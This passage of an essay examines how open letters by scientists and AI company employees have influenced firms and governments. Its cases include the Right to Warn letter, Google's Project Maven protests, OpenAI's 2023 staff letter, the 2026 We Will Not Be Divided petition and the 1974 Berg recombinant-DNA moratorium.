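Letters by company staff gathered signatures fastest. The signatories already worked together, so an organiser could reach hundreds of them in an afternoon through chat groups and word of mouth. They all knew about the event that had prompted the letter, so it didn't need to be explained. They were also demanding something specific from leaders who were about to make a decision, so waiting another week to improve the wording would have made the letter useless. *Pacing the Frontier* had the first two advantages but no such deadline.

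The October 2026 letter took longer partly because university scientists in 34 countries have no shared chat group or employer. Individual scientists can still respond quickly. Einstein, who was dying, replied to Russell by post within a week, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the staff letter within three days of Altman's dismissal. Most of the three months Russell spent collecting signatures went to replacing people who had declined and keeping those who had agreed from withdrawing.

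The table includes only statements that organisers managed to publish. Someone who tried to gather fifty professors in a week and got six would probably have given up quietly, so the true success rate of fast attempts must be lower than the table suggests. Organisers could do the slow parts in advance. They could agree on a short text with a group of senior scientists, check their identities, and collect conditional signatures that take effect when a certain number of them confirm that the moment has come. After an accident, each scientist would only have to answer one email.

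## How statements reach employees of AI companies

A statement by scientists can influence an AI company through its employees only if those employees hear about it and take the signatories seriously. Nobody has measured how many employees read any of the statements published since 2015, or how many changed their minds afterwards. News reports, signature lists, a few surveys and employees' own explanations are the only evidence, and they can show that a statement reached some people at a company, but rarely how many.

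### Routes into a company

Employees may hear of a statement because a colleague or manager signed it. Anthropic staff who opened *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day would have seen their chief executive and three other co-founders among the first twelve names. OpenAI staff would have seen their chief scientist and chief research officer among the first five. Signatures like these can reach people well outside research, and the signatories included a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. They also put pressure on subordinates. Nobody can tell from the list whether someone who signed after their boss agrees with the text or just wants to be seen to agree.

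Organisers and their friends also share drafts privately. The 2023 one-sentence statement about extinction reached staff at several companies before publication, and by September 2026 requests to sign had become routine for some people. According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the private AI safety group chats they were in. This route probably works best for safety researchers, who know the organisers and need the least persuading. Salespeople and chip engineers are more likely to learn of a statement after it is published.

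Statements can reach employees through friends who have left the company. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he explained his worries on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, credits his public explanation with starting the conversations that led to a joint letter by OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff. Academic supervisors are another link. Ilya Sutskever was once Geoffrey Hinton's doctoral student, and both signed the 2023 statement, though this doesn't show that either persuaded the other.

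The best-documented case of a text spreading inside the companies is a social media post by one person, who was not a senior scientist. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million views the next day, and The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) later reported more than 150 million. Very few of those views can have come from AI company staff, but researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed the post in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, according to a dozen employees interviewed for an article carried by The Irish Times.

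"It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat. "It's just public-facing now." The people in that chat already knew their colleagues were worried, so pluralistic ignorance can't have kept them quiet in public. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, thought they had been afraid of seeming alarmist. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind spoke out in the days after Coxon's post. All three, like Coxon, had already signed the July letter. The post seems to have changed what these researchers were willing to say in public more than what they believed.

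News reports can reach employees who don't follow safety debates, especially when the reports concern their own contracts. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had tied departing employees' shares to its non-disparagement terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that employees began raising concerns and that Sam Altman and other executives answered their questions at a meeting the following week. Scientists' statements rarely affect every employee's finances, so few could get a response that fast.

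Finally, leaders sometimes bring up a warning, which spreads it to staff who ignored the original. The day after the July letter came out, Altman said publicly that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, Axios reported. The week Coxon resigned, Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could slow down, perhaps together with other companies, but that some might not agree. Leaders who raise a warning also choose how to present it. Altman told staff about a problem of coordination between rivals, although Coxon had accused OpenAI of recklessness.

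### Whom researchers trust

The most relevant survey of whom AI researchers trust is from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least some questions. Each respondent rated five organisations, picked at random from a longer list, from 0 to 3 on how much they would trust them to shape advanced AI in the public interest.

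Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored highest, averaging above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Among technology companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored relatively well, and Facebook scored lowest of the American ones. Respondents working in the United States gave the US military 0.73.

These results suggest that researchers respect scientific standing and are wary of organisations with commercial or military aims. But Zhang and colleagues asked about organisations that might control AI, and someone could trust a scientific association to run a research programme and still ignore a letter from its president. The survey also under-represents senior scientists and company staff, because the people who answered were less cited than those who didn't and more likely to work at universities.

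The comments that employees left beside their signatures in July 2026 are more direct evidence, though few signatories wrote one. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, mentioned that Demis Hassabis supported having the ability to slow down. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited Hassabis approvingly too, so a technical leader's views can matter to employees at a rival company. But Hassabis is both a celebrated scientist and the person in charge of some of the most advanced AI systems, and it isn't clear from the comments which of these mattered to Chan and Smith.

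Employees draw on their knowledge of current systems when they explain their own views. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces Claude's base models. He wrote that the models do more of his team's work every month. His colleague Alex Cloud wrote his own code a year earlier, but now gives Claude instructions and lets it run the experiments. A professor outside the company can tell them little that is new about how capable the models are. Outside scientists may have more to offer on questions that working with Claude doesn't answer, such as whether a treaty could be enforced or whether a safety argument is sound.

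Coxon's experience at two of the companies he criticised probably made people more willing to listen to him. But his post also came less than two months after news of the attack on Hugging Face, and Axios thought it became far more explosive once Hubinger, who still led a team at Anthropic, publicly backed it. Support from someone who had stayed may have impressed colleagues more than the resignation did. Separating these explanations would require comparing how staff react to similar warnings from an outsider, a former colleague and a current one, and nobody has done that.

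Kokotajlo is hard to accuse of speaking out for money, because he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement. Company executives invite more suspicion, because regulation can protect established firms from new competitors. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature on the July letter "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" for roughly this reason. He still signed, although several companies' research chiefs were at the top of the list.

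There is even less evidence about how employees respond to hostility. They may well ignore someone who calls their employer evil, because it insults them too. Yet Coxon's accusation was not polite, and an Anthropic colleague called it "a good thing" that he had made the group chat's views public. Employees may be more tolerant of harsh language from someone they know than from a stranger, but this is a guess.

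When employees describe what changed their minds, they tend to mention events and their own work. Coxon said that incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had increased his concern, and that his decision to leave was "mostly a gradual emotional thing". Chan wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months, however often she revised her predictions. Neither credited a collective statement. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, did see a use for one, because he thought coordination would become possible once the wish to slow down was common knowledge in China, the United States and the various companies. Someone can value a statement for this reason without learning anything about AI from it.

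### Whether employees would act

Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers who opposed certain military uses of AI what they would do if their own organisation took up such work. Most opponents of each use said they would avoid the project, complain to a superior and sign a petition. For lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

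Respondents risk nothing by saying in a questionnaire that they would threaten to resign, so the true figures would probably be lower. Still, more of them were prepared to threaten their employer with resignation than to go to the media or post online. If that pattern holds at frontier AI companies, a scientist's statement could lead employees to object privately, and a public list would miss that part of its effect.

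More recent figures on staff are weak. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares. The concerns could be about capability or accuracy as well as safety, so a worker who said nothing about a chatbot's error rate would count towards the 82%. "AI workers" is also a very broad category, and the figure shouldn't be applied to frontier AI companies without knowing how many of their staff Movchan surveyed.

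AIWI has designed a better-targeted survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It is anonymous and includes trivial questions about the industry to catch people who don't work there. Its listed topics are awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosing them. The list doesn't include public statements by scientists, so the survey may not show whether employees read them, even if the response rate is high.

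### The Right to Warn letter

The conversations that followed Kokotajlo's departure led to the clearest case of senior scientists endorsing a statement by company staff. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name.

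The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have little obligation to tell anyone. Employees could inform the public, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much either, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks in question are not yet regulated. The signatories therefore made four requests of AI companies:

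1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish critics by interfering with financial benefits they have already earned.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns publicly as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. Don't retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

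They made a concession on the last point. Once a company has an adequate anonymous process, its staff should try that first.

Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell are listed below the letter's signatories under the heading "Endorsed by". Outside academics had supported Google staff in a similar way in 2018. The endorsement was particularly useful because nearly half the signatories were anonymous, so their reputations could not add to the letter's credibility. But none of the three scientists had worked at OpenAI, so they could support the principles but not confirm from experience what the company was like. It is unknown whether their names led any other OpenAI employee to read the letter. Fortune reported that Hinton and Russell later joined nine former OpenAI employees in another letter, which urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in the company's restructuring.

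Reactions to the Right to Warn letter varied with what people already thought of AI safety, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* had predicted. Its writer expected sceptics to complain that the letter made dire warnings without compelling evidence. *The Open Letter*, published by CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, criticises the signatories for writing about contracts instead of the dangers of AI. This is a little unfair, since their complaint was that the contracts prevented them from describing what they knew. But the criticism does show a weakness of letters by insiders, who may have to leave out their most persuasive evidence.

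### What changed before and after the letter

OpenAI had already made some of the changes the signatories wanted. According to OpenAI (2026), it introduced a hotline for anonymous concerns in April 2024. After the Vox report in May, Altman apologised for the exit agreements and said he was "genuinely embarrassed". On 23 May, 12 days before the letter, the company told former employees that it had not cancelled any of their vested shares and never would. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also removed the ban on criticism from its exit paperwork and released most former staff from the ban, but not those whose agreements bound both sides.

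Outsiders could not easily check which former OpenAI employees were now free to criticize the company, because the non-disparagement agreements also required people to keep the agreements themselves secret. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) therefore invites former employees who are no longer bound to say so publicly.

In October 2024, four months after the letter, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The AI safety section of the three-page policy covered violations of laws, regulations or company policies (OpenAI (2024)), which left out much of what worried the signatories. An employee who thought a model was dangerous but couldn't point to a broken rule might not have been covered.

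OpenAI replaced its earlier policy with a 13-page version in January 2026. The new policy made AI safety a separate category, with examples such as unsafe model outputs and gaps in testing, and committed OpenAI to acknowledging reports within two business days and giving an update within 30 days. AIWI had sent the company 13 recommendations on the earlier version and judged that the new one at least partly met eight of them. But it couldn't tell whether employees could go to court to enforce the promise of no retaliation, and it found nothing about how to appeal. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations.

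| Request | At OpenAI before the letter | At OpenAI by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risks | Ban dropped and most former staff released | Not a new change |
| Anonymous reporting to the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous company hotline | Published policy; some reports may reach the board; staff may go to regulators |
| Freedom to raise concerns publicly | Threat to vested shares withdrawn | Policy mainly covers reports to the company and to government |
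| No retaliation for public disclosure of confidential information as a last resort | No known commitment | Revealing trade secrets still forbidden, except in legally protected disclosures |

By January 2026, Anthropic had published a narrower whistleblowing policy, covering breaches of its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies answered that their policies explicitly protect people who report concerns in good faith. Outsiders can't verify such an answer if the company hasn't published its policy.

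It is very hard to say how much of this the letter caused. AIWI links OpenAI's decision to publish its policy to the controversy over exit agreements, which began before the letter. Whistleblowers also complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive, and US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about this on 1 August. California later passed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic seems to have acted under less pressure. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*) that the company appeared to be choosing openness without a scandal or direct demands from regulators.

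The letter reached at least two members of Congress, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, who cited it when they questioned Altman that summer. The two wrote that the employees had announced in the letter that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", but it doesn't contain those words.

Better policies are of little use to employees who don't know about them. A large share of the current and former insiders interviewed for AIWI's *AI Companies* didn't know about or didn't understand their company's internal reporting system. One respondent to an anonymous AIWI survey felt uncomfortable even asking about it. At least one former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took the training on how to report a concern.

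## Letters from employees who could leave

Most of the thirteen people who signed the Right to Warn letter had already left their companies, so they couldn't threaten to resign. Current employees can, and they don't need to say so, because a chief executive who gets a letter from 500 of the company's engineers has to think about what would happen if 50 of them went to a competitor.

### The bargaining argument

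Bargaining power is one side's ability to make disagreement harmful to the other side while avoiding or withstanding the harm to itself. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, takes this idea from research on trade unions and uses it to explain why AI researchers had won several disputes with their employers. Few of them belonged to a union, but companies found them very hard to replace. Demis Hassabis had made much the same point in 2019, when he said that researchers were scarce, so they should "vote with their feet" and refuse to work with companies whose results they disagreed with.

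Belfield examined five sources of bargaining power and thought four favoured the staff. The companies' products needed constant maintenance, and many of their customers were ordinary consumers, who might take the employees' side. The work required rare skills, so a company couldn't carry on with a skeleton crew. Demand for AI specialists also exceeded supply, and people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares.

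The fourth was employees' willingness to act together. In a small British survey, 16% of AI workers had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Only the formal structure of bargaining favoured employers, because staff had no unions and had often signed non-disclosure agreements.

Managers already know that any one researcher might leave. They learn from a joint letter that many might leave at once over the same issue, when replacements would be hardest to find. In deciding whether to give way, managers compare what they expect the departures to cost with the cost of the concession, but they also consider precedent, reputation and what they think is right.

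Belfield thought the staff's advantage might not last. Universities were training more AI specialists, and specialists who hadn't all met at the same few small conferences might be less willing to act together. But demand could grow as fast as supply. Estimates of the number of specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, so it was hard to say how scarce they were.

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed a contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI tools to analyse drone footage for a programme called Project Maven. The news site Gizmodo revealed the work in March 2018. By April, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors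 would ever build warfare technology.

The number of signatures later passed 4,000. Pulse's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI* puts the workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at 70,000, so about 6% of it signed. In the passages quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, the signatories warn that the project will damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", but they don't threaten to resign. They were part of that talent, so the warning implied that they might leave. In May, Fortune (2018) relayed a report that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest.

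Academics supported the staff with their own letter, published through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group co-founded by researchers worried about autonomous weapons. They backed the employees' demands and also wanted Google to support a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Lilly Irani, who co-wrote the letter, had worked at Google. More than 90 academics had signed when it came out, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, and close to 300 had signed by the time The Register published *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018).

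ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* describes the academics who signed it as people who study, teach and develop information technology. Although they couldn't resign from Google, they could make it harder for the company to recruit, because some of their students would have been engineers it hoped to hire. Nobody has tested whether Google's leaders saw the letter as a risk to recruitment.

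Google first defended the project. A spokesman said that most of the employees had signed before the company could explain it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Then on 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019. A week later Google published its AI Principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In October it also withdrew from bidding for a much larger Pentagon cloud contract.

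Signatories got most of what they wanted, though Google worked on Maven until the contract ended and never renounced all military work. The contract was worth only about $9 million. If losing an engineer cost Google, say, $300,000 in recruitment and delays, losing 30, less than 1% of the signatories, would have cost as much as the contract was worth. But Google probably gave up more than $9 million. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes Maven as part of a major push by Greene to sell cloud services to the government.

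Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025. Maven never stopped, because the data company Palantir took over the work. Even in 2018, some Google employees doubted that protest was a lasting solution. A few months after the Maven protest, two of them were circulating a letter against a censored search engine for China, and they complained that opposing one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

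### OpenAI's staff and the board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later, employees threatened in a letter to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and then resigned. At one count about 700 of some 770 staff (91%) had signed the letter, and 738 (96%) eventually did.

Leaving would have been unusually easy for OpenAI's staff because Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had jobs ready for all of them. They could move together, whereas a Google engineer who resigned over Maven had to find work alone. Microsoft also already ran OpenAI's models in its data centres. If the staff had left, the board would have been in charge of a company with almost no employees.

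Altman was back within days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. He still runs the company three years later. No other letter discussed here came with such an explicit threat or got such a quick result. However, the employees were demanding that their chief executive return, and their success doesn't show that staff could force a company to delay a model its chief executive wanted to release. To do that, they would have to oppose their leader, probably without another company offering to hire them all.

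### What has changed in the labour market

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) draws on interviews with current and former Google employees who thought that staff had lost much of their leverage since 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven and shares the reporter's surname, blamed layoffs and cost-cutting. She also said that Google had made it harder to organise after Maven by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A Google DeepMind researcher added that companies were using AI to reduce their headcounts. Managers who expect AI to replace engineers have less to fear from resignations, so the people who build the models may be weakening their own position.

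Google has also become tougher on protesters. In 2024 it fired some employees who had campaigned against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The campaigners told Fortune (2024) that no executive had contacted them about their concerns in three years.

A few senior people may still have enormous bargaining power. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a former research scientist at the company, describes trying to stop Google from making an unrestricted deal with the US military. He judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because each AI team depends on a few people who are hard to replace.

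An example with invented figures shows how he could be right. If replacing each of 100 engineers would cost $1 million, and 10% of them would really leave, the company's expected loss is $10 million. If losing one celebrated chief scientist would cost $1 billion, even a 5% chance of that happening would mean an expected loss of $50 million. A letter's influence could therefore depend more on one signatory than on the number of signatories.

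Turner put his hopes in Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, because he thought managers could more easily break up a larger group of senior people. In his example, the company offers each of them $15 million to stay. If a few accept, the others stop believing that their resignations would achieve anything, so they stay too.

### We Will Not Be Divided

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wouldn't permit domestic mass surveillance or weapons that kill people without human oversight. Anadolu Ajansı's *OpenAI ve Google çalışanlarından Pentagon'un yapay zeka taleplerine karşı açık mektup* reports that on 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to give in or risk losing its government contracts. He also threatened to label it a "supply chain risk". Meanwhile, the Pentagon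 was talking to Google and OpenAI about using their models for classified work.

Employees of those two companies responded with *We Will Not Be Divided*, in which they asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing to allow either use. They thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The letter was a deliberate attempt to create common knowledge, but it could only show where the staff stood. Each company's leaders still had to guess what the other company's leaders would do.

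The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. About half the signatories were anonymous when the list had just over 450 names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Outside organisers have an advantage at a company that has closed many of its internal mailing lists, and they can't lose their jobs for organising.

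*Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (Axios, 2026) reported on 27 February that more than 200 employees had signed the letter. By 10 March, nearly 900 had signed, according to Fortune (2026). Anadolu Ajansı counted about 90 signatories from OpenAI, or about 2% of its roughly 4,500 employees. The share at Google, a far larger company, was well below 1%. The signatories appealed to their leaders without threatening to leave.

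On 27 February, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted "all lawful use" but said the deal protected those red lines, a claim some analysts disputed. The deal led to staff dissent, customer boycotts of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Nolan reports that Altman then apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

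Google held out for two more months while its employees applied more pressure. Turner organised a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal, and it gathered about 250 signatures within a day or two. Dean and other Google employees also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google because it reminded them of the protests over Maven. If so, the 2018 letter was still affecting Google's dealings with the Pentagon a year after the company had dropped its weapons pledge.

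In late April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject all classified work. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. The contract states that the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of it.

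Few people seem to have resigned from Google over the Pentagon deal. Turner did, and knew of one other person who had, a director in Android security. Dean left in August 2026, on the day Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but Turner acknowledges that no public information connects Dean's departure to the deal.

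Outside academics published a letter supporting Google's staff in 2018, but Turner struggled to get similar help in 2026. On 25 February he attended a conference in Paris held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He asked Yoshua Bengio for a statement, but Bengio's office declined without giving a reason. Stuart Russell, who chairs the association's steering committee, agreed to try to arrange one. The association's interim director promised to poll its members, and nearly everyone in the hall raised a hand in favour of a statement. The association did not hold the poll or issue a statement, though Google did not sign for another two months.

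Turner gives only his own side, and he says Russell had warned that he might not have time before the deadline. But in September 2025, Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had all signed a call for international limits on AI, including bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Getting them to sign a general text was evidently much easier than getting them to intervene at two days' notice in a dispute with the US government.

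### A letter to a governor

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom vetoed it later that month.

Employees can put pressure on a company by withholding their work, but these signatories were addressing a governor, and they didn't threaten to leave their jobs. They could only tell Newsom that some of the people building advanced AI wanted the state to regulate it. This was useful information because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. But Newsom also heard from investors and members of Congress who wanted him to reject it, and he objected to rules that applied only to the largest models. He might well have vetoed the bill even if every signatory had threatened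 to resign. *Pacing the Frontier* was also addressed to a government, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

### Other reasons for giving way

| | Project Maven, 2018 | OpenAI, 2023 | SB 1047, 2024 | We Will Not Be Divided, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Google's chief executive | OpenAI's board | Governor of California | Leaders of Google and OpenAI |
| Share of staff who signed | About 6% of Alphabet | 91% to 96% | Unknown, but small | About 2% of OpenAI; under 1% of Google |
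| Threat to leave | Implied | Explicit, with jobs waiting | None | None |
| Result | Contract not renewed; weapons pledge | Altman reinstated | Veto | Both companies made deals with the Pentagon |
| How long it lasted | Pledge lasted 6 years 8 months | Altman still in charge after 3 years | No gain | OpenAI promised changes after a backlash |

These cases fit the bargaining argument, since the two letters that carried some threat succeeded and the other two mostly failed. But four cases are very few, and they differ in other ways that could explain the results just as well.

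Public pressure is a plausible explanation for Google's retreat in 2018. According to Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), Greene told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. She could have meant the press, the staff or both. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, reported that Google hoped to head off an employee rebellion, which suggests that the staff mattered. But journalists got much of their story from the letter, so the two kinds of pressure are hard to separate. In 2026 OpenAI apologised after customers boycotted ChatGPT and staff protested, while Google, whose deal got less attention, did not back down.

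At OpenAI in 2023, investors as well as employees pressed for Altman's return. Some investors considered suing the board, and Microsoft's job offers made the employees' threat to leave credible. The board was also divided, as Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed Altman, signed the letter calling for his return. The directors might have given way to investors even if far fewer employees had signed, though probably not so quickly.

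Some leaders may also have agreed with their staff already. Hinton recalled that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was upset about the company's military work in 2018, which suggests that the signatories had sympathisers among its leaders. But sympathy doesn't guarantee action. In March 2026, senior managers at Google assured Turner that the leadership cared about the same issues and wouldn't sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought the leadership would sign one, but couldn't persuade those managers.

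The Pentagon's bargaining power may explain the difference between 2018 and 2026 better than anything about the staff. Belfield points out that military AI work can go ahead only if employees, managers and the government all cooperate. In 2018 Google could satisfy its employees by giving up a small contract. By 2026 the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms, and Google had to worry about the same treatment. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had also accepted such terms, so a researcher who left Google in protest had few other large AI companies to go to.

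Finally, some people sign because their colleagues do. This can't have mattered much at Google, where more than 90% of employees signed neither letter, but it could have been powerful at OpenAI in 2023. Once 90% of a company has signed, everyone can see who hasn't, and the person the signers want back may soon be everyone's boss again. Many OpenAI employees also owned shares that could have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed.

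Weak evidence suggests that support for Altman was uneven. Nine people who had co-written an OpenAI paper on interpreting neural networks still worked at the company, and at an early count only five of them had signed. If each had been as likely to sign as the average employee, the probability of five or fewer signing would have been less than 1%. But someone may have picked out this group because its numbers looked odd, and some of the other four may have signed later. The directors gave way before anyone had to move to Microsoft, so it's impossible to know how many of the 738 signatories would have gone.

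## When scientists ask developers to change their practice

Scientists who ask a whole field to change its practice can't put pressure on it by threatening to resign, and many of the people they address work for rivals or live in other countries. They have to persuade the people doing the work, or hope that someone with money or legal authority will back them. Biologists persuaded their colleagues in 1974. The Future of Life Institute later held its 2017 meeting on AI principles at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where the biologists had decided what to do next.

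### The Berg letter

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut up DNA from different organisms and join the pieces, making what they called recombinant DNA. They usually copied it inside the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, warned that new DNA might spread this way among people, animals and plants, with unpredictable effects. The eleven signatories, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

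1. Making plasmids (small pieces of DNA that bacteria copy by themselves) that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins.
2. Linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA that copies itself.

They asked only for careful thought before a third type of experiment, which joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the following year. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated the danger and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

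The signatories would have to make the same sacrifice they were asking of others. In their notes they cite their own experiments as examples of the new technique, including unpublished results from three of the signatories. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had carried out the first cloning experiment with colleagues the year before, weren't on Berg's original committee but decided to sign together, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Berg had already stopped some of his own work. A colleague, Robert Pollack, had worried that tumour genes from Berg's laboratory might get into *E. coli*, and Berg couldn't say for certain that his staff were safe.

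Many of the researchers who would have to comply heard about the request before it was published. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how Daniel Nathans, one of the signatories, presented the recommendations at a workshop in Belgium in May 1974 and found general agreement. David Baltimore did the same at a meeting in New York State shortly afterwards. Twelve researchers from Europe and Israel then wrote to the head of their organisation, asking it to consider safety rules and special laboratories.

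Some people distrusted the Americans. Charles Weissmann, who ran a molecular biology institute in Zürich, remembered someone complaining of a "closed shop", in which the Americans had interesting first results and would keep exploring them while a moratorium held everyone else back. Berg seems to have understood the problem. He told the British biologist Sydney Brenner that people from outside America had to help write the coming conference's recommendations, and Brenner joined the organising committee.

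The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but the moratorium was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation became known. It's still a strong result, because biologists gained little from an experiment they kept secret, and the few groups able to do this work met at the same conferences.

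The request had some force because the NIH funded most recombinant DNA projects in the United States, and anyone who ignored the moratorium would soon have needed another grant. However, the National Library of Medicine mentions the threat of withholding money only for the official guidelines of 1976, so it's unclear whether anyone worried about losing funding in 1974. Journals could also have refused to publish the results of experiments covered by the moratorium, removing most of the reason to do them, but the Library doesn't credit editors with helping to enforce it.

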